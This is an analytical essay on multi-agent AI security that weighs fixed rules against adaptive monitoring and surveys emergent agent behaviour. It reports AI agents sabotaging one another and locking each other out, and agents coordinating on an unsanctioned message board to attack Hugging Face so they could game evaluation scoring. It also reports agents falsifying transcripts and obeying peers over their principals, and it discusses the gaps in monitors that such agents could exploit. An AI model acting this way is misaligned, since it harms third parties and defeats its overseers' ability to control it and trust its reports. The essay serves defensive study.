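# Static rules, emergent behaviour and adaptive monitoring in multi-agent security

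## What are static rule sets, emergent behaviour and adaptive monitoring?

Multi-agent security is the study of how to secure systems in which several AI agents interact. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when they make their own decisions and affect one another through messages or a shared environment. Examples include a team of coding agents working on one codebase and the pricing agents of two rival shops, which may never exchange messages but still react to each other's prices.

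Multi-agent security got its name at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) set out a research agenda for it. Its definition includes several features that matter for defence. Agents may hold private information, they may pursue their own objectives or those of a principal (the person or organisation they act for), and they can adapt to what other agents do. They also tend to communicate in free-form language rather than through the rigidly defined interfaces of older distributed software, so a defender can no longer list every valid message in advance.

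Some researchers conclude from features like these that rules fixed in advance cannot secure such systems, and that defenders need monitors that change along with the agents. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how we define fixed rules, emergence and monitoring.

### Rules written in advance

A static rule set consists of permissions, prohibitions, signatures or thresholds that somebody writes before deployment and that stay the same whatever the system does. Access permissions, the most familiar kind, specify which agent may use which file, tool or account. The usual guide for setting them is the principle of least privilege, under which each agent gets only the access its task requires. An allow-list permits only listed items, such as websites, programs or recipients. A signature is a stored description of a known attack, which software compares with incoming events. A numerical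 threshold sets a limit, such as 100 requests a minute, and triggers an alarm or a block above it. A developer can also write a prohibition, such as "never share customer data", into an agent's prompt, the text that instructs the model. Such a prohibition depends on the model's compliance, whereas software outside the agent enforces a permission or a threshold.

A static rule set can still take context into account. Security engineers distinguish role-based access control, which ties permissions to predefined roles, from attribute-based access control, which also considers circumstances such as time, location or clearance level. Schroeder de Witt and co-authors call attribute-based control dynamic in the current version of their paper. But a rule that blocks access at night produces different decisions at noon and midnight while the rule itself stays the same, so it is still static in the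 sense used here.

Static does not mean local either, though the two ideas often travel together. A local rule is one that a defender can check by looking at one agent alone. A group-level property holds or fails only for the agents taken together. The two distinctions cut across each other:

| | Looks at one agent | Looks at the group |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before deployment | A list of tools that one agent may call | A cap on the total spending of all agents per day |
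| Revised during operation | A learned profile of one agent's usual tool calls | A learned model of which agents usually message which |

A cap on total spending is also a hard limit, a constraint that the environment enforces whatever the agents intend. Critics of static rules often argue against only the top left cell of the table, then draw a conclusion about the whole top row.

### Emergence

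Emergent behaviour is a group pattern that arises from interaction between agents and that nobody specified for any single agent. Philosophers have long argued over what emergence is, and some accounts give the whole a power over its parts that the parts cannot explain. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, finds that sort of power "uncomfortably like magic" and offers a more modest notion.

The states of a system's parts are its microstates, and a rule D, the microdynamic, governs how they change from one moment to the next. The system's macrostates are features of the whole that consist entirely of microstates. A macrostate P is weakly emergent if and only if it can be derived from D and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying D repeatedly and observing the result. The balance of a savings account at a fixed interest rate is not weakly emergent, because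 a formula gives the balance after a thousand years with about as little computation as after one. Weakly emergent macrostates have no such shortcut, and the work of predicting them grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead one looks.

Bedau's main illustration is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives if two or three were. This rule produces the glider, a pattern of five cells that travels one cell diagonally every four steps, although the rule contains nothing about travelling. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and releases gliders and other debris. Bedau writes that, as far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow forever was to let the game run.

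The definition concerns which derivations exist, not which ones people have found, so even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. Some philosophers doubt this. The later paper *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Wilson's objection that a definition based on non-derivability can only be about knowledge, and responds with a metaphysical reading of its own. This dispute matters less for security, because people who write rules before deployment have the same difficulty predicting a macrostate under the looser variants Bedau mentions. In one such variant, the macrostate could be derived without simulation, but only in more steps than any human could grasp.

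Weak emergence means that a designer cannot work out the group's behaviour from the agents' specification alone and must run the system to find out. A test run shows only what the group did under one set of external conditions, which for language-model agents include every user request and every chance element in the models' output. Behaviour that is unpredictable in detail can still have firm limits. In the Game of Life, a cell responds only to its immediate neighbours, so no influence can cross the grid faster than one cell per step. This can be proved without a simulation, and it holds even for patterns nobody has seen. Bedau's definition therefore supports the view that designers cannot foresee every harmful pattern, but not the stronger view that no rule written in advance can contain one.

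Computer engineers encountered emergent failures well before language models. Jeffrey Mogul's *Emergent (Mis)behavior vs. Complex Software Systems* (2006) catalogued the forms they take. In thrashing, programs compete for a scarce resource such as memory until the machine spends most of its time shuffling data between them instead of doing useful work. In unwanted synchronisation, components that should act at different times all use a shared resource at once. In oscillation, the system swings back and forth because each part keeps correcting for what the others have just done. Schroeder de Witt and co-authors give the example of several climate controllers in one building that alternate between heating and cooling as each responds to the rest, even though nobody is attacking the building and every controller works. Once engineers know the form an oscillation takes, they can detect it with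 a fixed rule that counts reversals per hour. Mogul's catalogue is therefore mildly encouraging for static rules, since it suggests that at least some emergent failures come in recurring types.

Other kinds of emergence may be harder to list. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, includes "emergent agency" among seven risk factors. The worry is that a collection of agents could acquire capabilities or goals that none of its members has, so that the group behaves like a single agent. Thrashing is a malfunction that tends to show up as lost performance, but a group that had become competent at something nobody intended might show no such loss.

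Emergent behaviour can be useful or harmful. It is useful when it serves the people and systems the agents answer to, and harmful when it damages them. People put agents into teams because the team may achieve what a single agent cannot. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study commissioned by the Australian government, compares agents to a human team and says that what emerges "can be brilliant, dysfunctional or even dangerous". The same pattern can be useful in one case and harmful in another. For example, agents that copy one another's methods will spread a bad method in the same way as a good one.

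### Signatures, anomalies and baselines

Computer security has long had two ways of detecting attacks and misuse in a running system. Signature detection compares events with previously recorded descriptions of attacks. It is quick and gives few false alarms when the descriptions are narrow, but it has no description of a new attack to compare events with. Anomaly detection describes normal behaviour and flags whatever departs from it, so it needs no prior knowledge of the particular attack. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) is the classic statement of this approach and is based on the hypothesis that someone exploiting a system's weaknesses will use it abnormally. Software following the model reads a computer's audit records, keeps statistical profiles of how users normally behave (when they log in, which files they open) and reports activity that fits the profiles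 badly.

Adaptive monitoring of AI agents descends from this idea. It means watching a running system with a model of acceptable behaviour that a person or program revises as the system changes. The monitor uses the trace, the ordered record of what the agents did and said. Its current description of normal behaviour is the baseline, and a departure from the baseline is an anomaly. The baseline must be revised because of drift, which is gradual change in how the agents or the group behave. By June, a baseline from January may no longer describe any of the agents.

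Denning's hypothesis obscures a gap in this scheme. Anomalies are unusual events, but a defender wants to find harmful ones. The two may coincide often enough for a human clerk with settled habits. In a group of agents valued for finding new ways of doing things, however, a departure from the baseline may well be an improvement. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable events that a monitor flags, and precision is the share of flagged events that are harmful. When harm is rare, precision can be low even if the false-positive rate is also low. Suppose that 10 events in 10,000 are harmful, and that a monitor catches all 10 while flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It raises about 100 false alarms, or ten for each harmful event, so its precision is roughly 9 per cent.

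### The claim and its wording

The May 2025 version of *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, written by Schroeder de Witt alone, briefly argues against static rules. It says that agents in decentralised networks can develop strategies that undermine the system from within, without instructions to do so or an outside intrusion. These strategies escape traditional security measures, which "typically assume static protocols or known adversaries". The paper therefore calls for runtime monitoring and adaptive defences.

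Assuming static protocols means assuming that the form of a legitimate exchange is known and does not change. Assuming known adversaries means starting from a threat model, a description of who might attack, with what means and to what end. Signatures depend heavily on this second assumption because each one records something an earlier attacker did, but thresholds hardly depend on it. The current version of the paper gives a hypothetical example in which a coordinating agent pursues a legitimate goal by assigning other agents resource-intensive tasks, and overloads a system as a result. There is no attacker, but a simple limit on requests would still stop the overload. The absence of an attacker is therefore a serious problem for signatures and a small one for thresholds.

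The evidence Schroeder de Witt cites here comes from games and simulations in which agents found unforeseen exploits in hide-and-seek, learned to mislead others by modelling their beliefs, and learned betrayal in hidden-role games. These results show that harmful strategies can arise without an instruction to be harmful. But the experiments did not compare a static rule set with an adaptive monitor, so they don't show how much either would have caught. The word "typically" also matters, because a claim about what traditional measures usually assume is much weaker than a claim about what fixed rules could ever do.

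The fifth section of the May version makes a more ambitious argument, based on the "edge of chaos". In complexity science, this is a regime between rigid order and randomness where, according to some theories of collective intelligence, new capabilities emerge. If groups of agents are most adaptable and creative there, their operators will have reason to keep them there. The section argues that behaviour in this regime is too unpredictable for static analysis and much traditional verification, and that small disturbances spread fast, so a local attack can become a global failure. Clumsy interventions may also tip the network into chaos or freeze it. The section concludes that defenders need methods that detect anomalies in evolving interaction patterns "rather than relying on fixed signatures", and self-healing mechanisms modelled on biological robustness.

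The argument is interesting but loose. Schroeder de Witt does not present evidence that groups of language-model agents operate in this regime, or that they work best in it, and the theory behind the idea predates such agents by decades. The warning about interventions also applies to adaptive defences as much as to static ones. A monitor that quarantines an agent in response to an anomaly disturbs the balance too, and one that constantly revises its own criteria further complicates an already unstable system. And if the group's behaviour is so hard to predict, it is not obvious that a baseline learned from its past is a good guide to what is acceptable next.

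The current version, 1.0, written with co-authors, keeps the sentence about static protocols and known adversaries in almost the same place. The edge-of-chaos argument has moved to an epilogue, where it is described as a "tentative future vision" for an era of decentralised superintelligence, and a long section on governance has replaced it. The paper also cautions against relying only on detection, because some threats may show no observable difference from ordinary behaviour. For these it recommends constraints on permissions, resources, shared state and interaction protocols that limit the worst possible harm even if nobody identifies its source. Such constraints can be static, so the paper that supplies the best-known wording of the case against fixed rules now also makes a case for some of them. The Gradient Institute's recommendations are similarly mixed, combining fixed message formats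 and narrow permissions with monitoring of the whole population of agents.

"Static rules cannot secure multi-agent systems" is thus several assertions run together, and it is easier to judge them one at a time.

- Fixed rules miss group-level harm. To establish this, one must produce a case in which every agent passes every check and the group still does damage. Such cases exist, but they count against local rules in the first place, and against fixed rules only if no fixed rule about the group would have caught the damage.
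- Fixed rules go out of date. This is a claim about time. The test is to apply one unchanged rule set to the same system early and late, and to see whether it misses more harm, or blocks more legitimate work, as the agents change.
- Monitoring can do better. Here the test is a comparison on the same traces between an adaptive monitor and a well-made static rule set, one that includes group-level limits, with false alarms counted as well as catches.

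The first two claims could be true and the third false. Rules might miss a lot and become less effective over time, while the available monitors miss just as much, raise more false alarms, or gradually learn to treat harmful behaviour as normal because it has become common.

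## What good and bad behaviour has emerged among interacting AI agents?

Before most AI agents were built on language models, groups of them were already doing things nobody had specified. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes an early and much-cited case, in which OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, and boxes and ramps that agents could move or lock in place. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually comes to repeat those that earn a reward. Hiders earned a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' reward was the reverse. Neither side was rewarded for touching a box or a ramp.

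After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps away at the edge of the play area. By 380 million games, though the researchers had expected no further strategies, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. They could do this because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

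Nobody specified these strategies, and only the researchers judged whether they were good or bad. Baker and colleagues include box-riding in six stages of increasingly complex strategy, which they present as evidence that competition teaches useful skills. In their discussion, they also list it among the ways the agents exploited small inaccuracies in the simulation, which they call "unwanted behaviors". The judgement depends on whether the aim is to produce inventive agents or a faithful simulation.

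The team also tracked how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked. Shelter-building changed these simple statistics a lot, but box-riding, one of the two strategies that had surprised the researchers, only slightly increased box movement, so someone watching the statistics alone could easily have missed it.

### Helping

Language models let researchers study agents that discuss their plans in words. Chen, Su and colleagues (2023) built *AgentVerse*, a framework that recruits a team of agents for a task, has them agree on a plan and carry it out, and then gives them feedback. They used it to watch small teams craft objects in Minecraft. When one agent planned to gather all the sugar cane for making paper while its partner waited, the partner proposed that they both gather it. In another episode, an agent handed its materials to a teammate that had the crafting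 table. Agents that had finished their own share also offered to help one that was still collecting leather.

The framework included instructions for the agents to work together, but it did not specify any of these offers. The researchers called them "volunteer behaviors" and judged them good because they sped up the shared task. The study describes individual episodes, so it shows that agents can behave this way but not how often they do.

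A larger experiment measured the benefits of cooperation, though its results are not easy to interpret. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes giving 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and the task of finding security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. The agents were instructed to review one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, other agents searched assigned parts of the code without contact. With Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

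That is about three times as many vulnerabilities per token, but roughly half of the group's finds came from parts of the projects where the independent agents had not been told to look. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in the parts that both searched. Unlike the independent agents, the coordinated agents could talk to each other and choose where to search, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference was due to cooperation. The two methods had only 12 finds in common, so they at least complement each other.

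The agents in the group specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability and built their own tools without being told to do either. Anthropic treats this as useful, and it is for someone who wants to repair the software, but the same division of labour would be just as useful to an attacker.

### Copying and agreement

Agents in a group also adjust to one another, and whether that helps depends largely on whether the others are right. In one of the Minecraft episodes, an agent began crafting items the team didn't need, and it returned to the task after two teammates criticised it. Chen and colleagues call this conformity and regard it as useful. But in their tests on mathematics problems, agents built on the older model GPT-3.5 sometimes abandoned a correct answer because another agent wrongly told them it was mistaken. This accounted for roughly 10 per cent of the errors, and the team scored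 slightly lower (80.8 per cent) than a version of the system in which one agent made the decisions (82.4 per cent). The researchers did not see this problem in agents built on GPT-4.

Stronger models still have this problem to some extent. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, for example in a hiring decision. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but adding the facts that only individual agents knew should have led them to the better one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes, compared with between 17 and 36 per cent for the other models. A single agent given all the facts was almost always right, but the groups tended to rely on what everyone already knew.

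Agreement can also form without any discussion. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language-model agents play a naming game, usually in populations of 24. In each game, the program picked two agents at random, and each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained points if their choices matched and lost the same number if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five games, and its prompt did not mention that it belonged to a larger population.

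The whole population still settled on one letter with each of the four models tested. Three of the models reached agreement by the fifteenth round, and populations of up to 200 agents also agreed. The researchers had rewarded agents for matching within pairs, but not for agreement across the population. The outcome is hard to call good or bad, because no letter was better than another.

The choice of letters was more surprising. The letters were interchangeable, so each should have become the convention about equally often, but populations favoured some over others. Individual agents' preferences explained part of this. However, agents built on two of the models (Llama-2-70b-Chat and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) showed no statistically significant preference among the ten letters in their first game, when they had no memory to go on, yet their populations still favoured particular letters. Ashery and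 colleagues call this collective bias.

To find its source, they reduced the list to two names, which were M and Q in one case they report in detail. An agent whose first game succeeded used the same name in its second game 99.4 per cent of the time, and an agent whose first game failed switched 97.3 per cent of the time. After two games, agents still showed no overall preference between the names, but a difference appeared in the third. After one history of two mismatches, agents chose M with a probability of 0.848. After the same history with the letters exchanged, they chose Q with a probability of only 0.451. Agents that treated the names alike would have produced the same figure both times. Choices like these made M more common in successful games, and because agents repeated what had succeeded, the population moved towards M.

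Each agent leans towards M when it has a certain kind of mixed history, so it goes a little too far to say that no individual agent has the bias. The researchers tested individual agents with empty memories, and the lean does not show under that condition. A tester could have found it without running a population by giving one agent many different histories. The study is good evidence that a standard check of a single agent can miss the cause of a group's behaviour, but weaker evidence that no check of a single agent could find it.

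The copying that sustains a convention can also overturn it. In a further experiment, Ashery and colleagues took a population that had already settled on a name and added agents that always used the alternative. Once these agents passed a critical share of the population, everyone else switched to their name, and below that share the population stayed mixed. The critical share was smaller when the established name was the one that populations tended not to favour.

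Agents can also act alike without copying each other. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on a shared programming project, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name because they ran on the same model and faced the same situation. This was only a nuisance, but in another experiment the agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. This is the kind of congestion Mogul catalogued, and a fixed request limit would be an obvious remedy. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols, but adds that its success would depend on the agents' prompts and on how readily the model collaborates.

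### Sabotage and truces

Chen and colleagues also saw what they call destructive behaviour, in which an agent occasionally attacked other agents or destroyed a village library to get materials instead of gathering them. No one had asked for this, and the researchers treated it as a safety concern. It is less clear that the behaviour was emergent in the sense used here. Unlike attacking another agent, destroying a library doesn't require a second agent, so it may show only that the agent's goal was poorly specified.

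Anthropic produced a clearer case of conflict between agents by placing three copies of one model on a shared software project and telling each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model it tested. The agents quickly began treating each other's changes as deliberate obstruction and sabotaged each other's work, sometimes with self-replicating malware.

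With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the episodes ended in a truce, often after the agents had worked out that they were following conflicting instructions and asked a human to step in. With the earlier models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent shutting out the others or never ended. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace, so greater capability did not simply bring better behaviour.

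The experimenters had specified the conflict but not the sabotage, which Anthropic judged to be misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what the developers intend). Each of the three instructions was harmless on its own, and the trouble arose only because they were incompatible, which is a property of the group. But the sabotage consisted of acts that a local rule could forbid, such as disabling another agent's account. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary instructions can cause harm in combination, but it doesn't give critics of fixed rules the example they need, which is harm that such rules couldn't prevent.

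Even the peaceful endings are hard to classify, because they can be useful emergence for the project's owner and harmful emergence for the users whose instructions the agents dropped. In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents settled the matter with a contest over which language performed best. The losers accepted the result and gave up the task their users had set them. This was good for the shared project, but two of the three users did not get what they had asked for. In one of these episodes, the eventual winner had looked for a test that would seem neutral to the others but favour its own language.

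### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, helping and copying among agents contributed to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills internally on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. It had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work in isolation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with the safety organisation Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them went on to take part in the attack.

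OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, attributes roughly 5 per cent of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model he names.

Nobody at OpenAI had specified the message board or the attack, and OpenAI judged both to be misaligned. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation scored their work, so that they could pass without a proper solution.

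Much of what the agents did on the way there would have counted as good teamwork in another setting. They divided up the work, shared what they found and answered requests for help. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others, which is the same general kind of volunteering as in Minecraft, though these agents had more to lose. METR thinks the group reached several intermediate goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. OpenAI does not regard communication itself as the problem. It trains and deploys agents that work together on one task, and it believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from that training. If so, the harmful behaviour grew out of a useful one that OpenAI had deliberately taught.

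Agents also seem to have been influenced by other agents' example. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. In their written reasoning, they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. METR attributes their participation to a belief that the group's research would be broadly useful and to a general inclination to help "peers". OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated over an unauthorised action, then took it because it treated another agent's posted go-ahead as authorisation.

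It is uncertain how much the agents were influenced by seeing what others did. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to come across the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 533 agents were therefore not a random sample, and they may have been especially open to influence because the other agents' example justified what they were already doing. METR's figure describes what happened once such agents were together, not how many of them would have done something similar alone.

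Some agents objected. OpenAI quotes some that called the activity unethical and left, and others that rejected a particular tactic. A few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Anderson, whose article came out on the same day as OpenAI's account, knew of no agents that had tried to report or stop the group, so public understanding of the incident was still changing.

The behaviour seems to have recurred. Agents had used an earlier message board during training from May onwards. OpenAI wiped that board in early July as a side effect of repairs, without its security leaders knowing what it was. By 8 July, agents had built another. Anderson also reports that the UK AI Security Institute saw unsanctioned coordination between copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in its own tests, although he considers that case less serious.

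The incident is limited evidence about monitoring because an important part of the monitoring was off. OpenAI normally uses chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read the reasoning a model writes down before it acts, on many of its training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. These monitors did not run on the evaluations involved in the incident, which Anderson describes as an intentional decision. The attack therefore doesn't show that such monitors fail against a large group of agents.

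Other warnings did reach staff. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but misjudged the finding and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

OpenAI has since tested its monitors on records of the incident and concludes that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also states that OpenAI's production safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. These claims are plausible, but OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitor's recall, the share of harmful events that a monitor catches, so the monitor should be expected to do well on this case. The claims also don't cover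 false alarms.

METR could not check the claims because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. Its own findings also call for caution, because the investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, so a defender can't assume that a trace is accurate.

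### From simulations to deployed systems

The laboratory studies show that certain behaviours are possible, but they provide much less evidence of how common these are among agents at work. Anthropic deliberately gave all three agents in its programming experiment incompatible instructions, so the sabotage rate applies to groups already in conflict. Anthropic based the experiment on something it had seen in real deployments, but it does not say how often such conflicts occur there. The naming game is even further from ordinary use, because its agents had no other work to do and no human user to interrupt them, and each population ran on a single model. The later paper *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* mentions continuing doubts about whether simulated populations are valid and representative, but these mainly concern simulations that stand in for human societies, which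 Ashery and colleagues explicitly do not attempt. It is still unclear whether their naming-game result carries over to deployed agents with different models, tasks and histories.

Laboratory groups may be too uniform. Anthropic expects agents in the wild to vary more in their behaviour, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models. It still expects them to act more alike than people would when many of them face the same situation. If so, its experiments exaggerate how often agents all make the same mistake at once, but the risk remains wherever one model handles a large share of similar work.

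Small changes in the set-up can also greatly change how agents behave. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. The July agents attacked real systems, but they ran with fewer safeguards than customers' agents have, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT's agents would do the same. Nor is good behaviour under ChatGPT's conditions reliable evidence that the same model would behave well elsewhere.

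A test that reveals no new behaviour doesn't guarantee that none will emerge later. Baker and colleagues would have missed box-riding if they had stopped training when they thought the agents had run out of strategies. Anderson adds that tests of single agents, which still make up nearly all the evaluations that developers publish, can't show how a larger group would develop or what it could do.

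## Why can agents that each obey the rules still make the whole system insecure?

A local rule could have forbidden the sabotage in Anthropic's programming experiment. Fixed rules have more trouble preventing damage by a group of agents when each agent's behaviour is acceptable by itself. Schroeder de Witt and co-authors treat this as the basic problem of their field and call security in multi-agent systems "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. They cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which two language models used together produced vulnerable code in 43 per cent of attempts, compared with under 3 per cent for either model alone.

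That result shows that tests of single models can miss a danger. The argument against local rules has a stronger conclusion, that any set of local rules that doesn't block acceptable work will let some kinds of harm through, however carefully they are written.

### What one agent's record leaves out

A local rule applies to only one agent's part of the group's trace, which we can call that agent's view. A set of local rules allows a trace exactly when each agent's view satisfies that agent's rule. If each agent's view is the same in a harmless trace as in a harmful one, each rule gives the same result for both. The rules therefore allow both traces or forbid both.

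Suppose two agents share a folder. One removes customers' names from a data file, and the other publishes a report with that file attached. If the redaction happens first, the public gets anonymous figures, but if the publication happens first, the names become public and the later redaction can't undo that. In both cases, each agent sees only its own action, which it had permission to take.

The example depends on what the views contain. If the publishing agent reads the file before attaching it, its view will include the names in the harmful case, and a local rule could look for them. Timestamps also make the views differ, but a single timestamp doesn't show whether the redaction came first. Suppose the publication happens at 10:05 and the redaction at 10:10. Publishing at 10:05 would have been fine if the redaction had happened at 10:00, and redacting at 10:10 would have been fine if the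 publication had happened at 10:15.

More generally, if each agent's view of a harmful trace also occurs in some harmless trace, then any local rules that allow all the harmless traces must also allow the harmful one. The matching harmless trace can be different for each agent.

The condition that the rules allow all harmless traces is important, because local rules can secure a group if they are strict enough to block some acceptable work too. For example, a manager could require the redacting agent to finish by 10:00 and forbid the publishing agent to publish before then. Both rules are local, and nothing leaks as long as both agents comply. But a report whose data was ready at 8:30 now has to wait needlessly until 10:00.

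Another remedy is to add the missing information to the agent's view. The redacting agent could stamp the file when it finishes, and the publishing tool could reject files without a stamp. This rule still applies to one agent, but that agent's view now includes whether the other has finished redacting the file.

Human approval has the same weakness as local rules if each approval covers only one agent. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe approval screens that list each agent's tools separately but never show the whole sequence that results when one agent's work triggers another's. They used generative AI to draw up their list of threats and had an expert review it, so the example is plausible but doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

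### Forty purchasing agents

Local rules can miss the combined size of agents' actions as well as their order. Suppose forty agents buy supplies for forty sites, and a rule limits each agent to 1,000 units a week. Each site normally needs 500 units, so together they need 20,000, which is all their supplier holds. Then all forty agents see the same signal of a coming shortage, and each orders 900 units to be safe. Every order is within the limit, but the total is 36,000, or 16,000 more than the supplier has. Nobody attacked the system, the agents exchanged no messages, and ordering extra before a shortage is sensible for a single buyer.

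Each agent sees the signal and its own order. If the agents can't see the supplier's stock, they would have seen the same thing in a week when the supplier held 40,000 units and could fill every order. No set of local rules can allow the orders in that week and forbid them in the week when the supplier couldn't fill them all.

Different rules deal with this problem at different costs:

| Rule | Shortage signal: 36,000 ordered, 20,000 in stock | Real surge: 36,000 needed, 40,000 in stock | One site needs 900, the others very little |
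|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1,000 per agent | Allows 16,000 too many | Allows all | Allows all |
| At most 500 per agent | Prevents the excess | Blocks 16,000 needed units | Blocks 400 needed units |
| At most 20,000 for the group | Prevents the excess | Blocks 16,000 needed units | Allows all |
| Group total no higher than current stock | Prevents the excess | Allows all | Allows all |

A group cap of 20,000 units fixes the original case and interferes less than a cap of 500 per agent, because one site can still order more when the others order less. But the group cap also needs a rule for sharing the stock. If the supplier fills orders as they arrive, 22 agents get their full 900 units, the next gets 200, and the other 17 get nothing.

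The cap also blocks a legitimate surge. If an epidemic raises the real need to 900 units per site and the supplier has stocked up in time, the same total of 36,000 is harmless and useful. A cap tied to the supplier's current stock handles both situations and is still a static rule, because only the stock figure changes. But it requires live access to that figure, and it doesn't separate real need from panic. If the supplier held 40,000 units and the shortage signal was false, the agents could still hoard 36,000.

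### What a monitor of one execution can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program step by step and halting it when its next step would break a policy. Firewalls and most of an operating system's access checks work this way. Such a monitor has a record of the current execution so far, but no information about what the program will do later or what it might have done instead.

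This restricts the policies it can enforce in three ways:

- The policy must judge every execution by itself. In symbols, there must be a test P̂ on single executions such that a set of executions Π satisfies the policy exactly when P̂(σ) holds for every σ in Π.
- Later steps must not be able to repair a violation. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that something will put it right.
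- Every violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, which require that some specified bad thing never happens. Schneider proves that monitors of this class can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. For example, a monitor can't guarantee that no user ever waits longer than a set number of seconds, because time keeps passing even if it halts the program. Monitors that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce somewhat more.

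One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor that enforces it has two states. It starts in a state that permits everything and moves to the other when the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending, so the monitor halts the program if it tries to send a message. The rule never changes, but whether it permits a message depends on whether the program has already read a file.

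With a small variation, the monitor can handle the report example. It starts in a state for data with names, moves to a second state when the redaction is complete, and permits publication only in that second state. This fixed rule prevents the leak without delaying acceptable work, as long as the monitor receives both agents' actions in the right order. Schneider's theory allows for this because the monitored target can be anything from a single object to an entire system.

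Schneider also describes distributed systems in which each computer runs its own monitor for the policies that concern it alone. This reduces communication, and enforcing each policy requires trusting only one computer. But together the monitors enforce only the conjunction of these local policies, so an execution passes if each computer's part of it satisfies that computer's policies. If one agent reads the file and another sends the message, neither agent's monitor records both actions. Giving every agent its own copy of the policy therefore doesn't enforce it for the group.

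Even a single monitor for the whole group works only if it receives every relevant action, can stop the agents, and is protected from tampering by them. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways of sending a message, some of them deeply buried, and that the rule's author has to find them all. This is hard when agents can communicate through any file or web page they share. The rule's author could easily miss a channel like the unsanctioned message board in the Hugging Face incident.

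### Requirements that one trace cannot settle

In both examples, someone with the complete trace and the stock figures could tell whether harm had occurred. For some requirements, even the complete record of a run isn't enough to tell whether they were met. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of such requirements. It models a system as the set of all traces the system could produce. A trace property is a set of allowed traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces belong to that set. A hyperproperty is a set of allowed systems, and so a set of sets of traces, which lets it express requirements about how a system's traces relate to each other.

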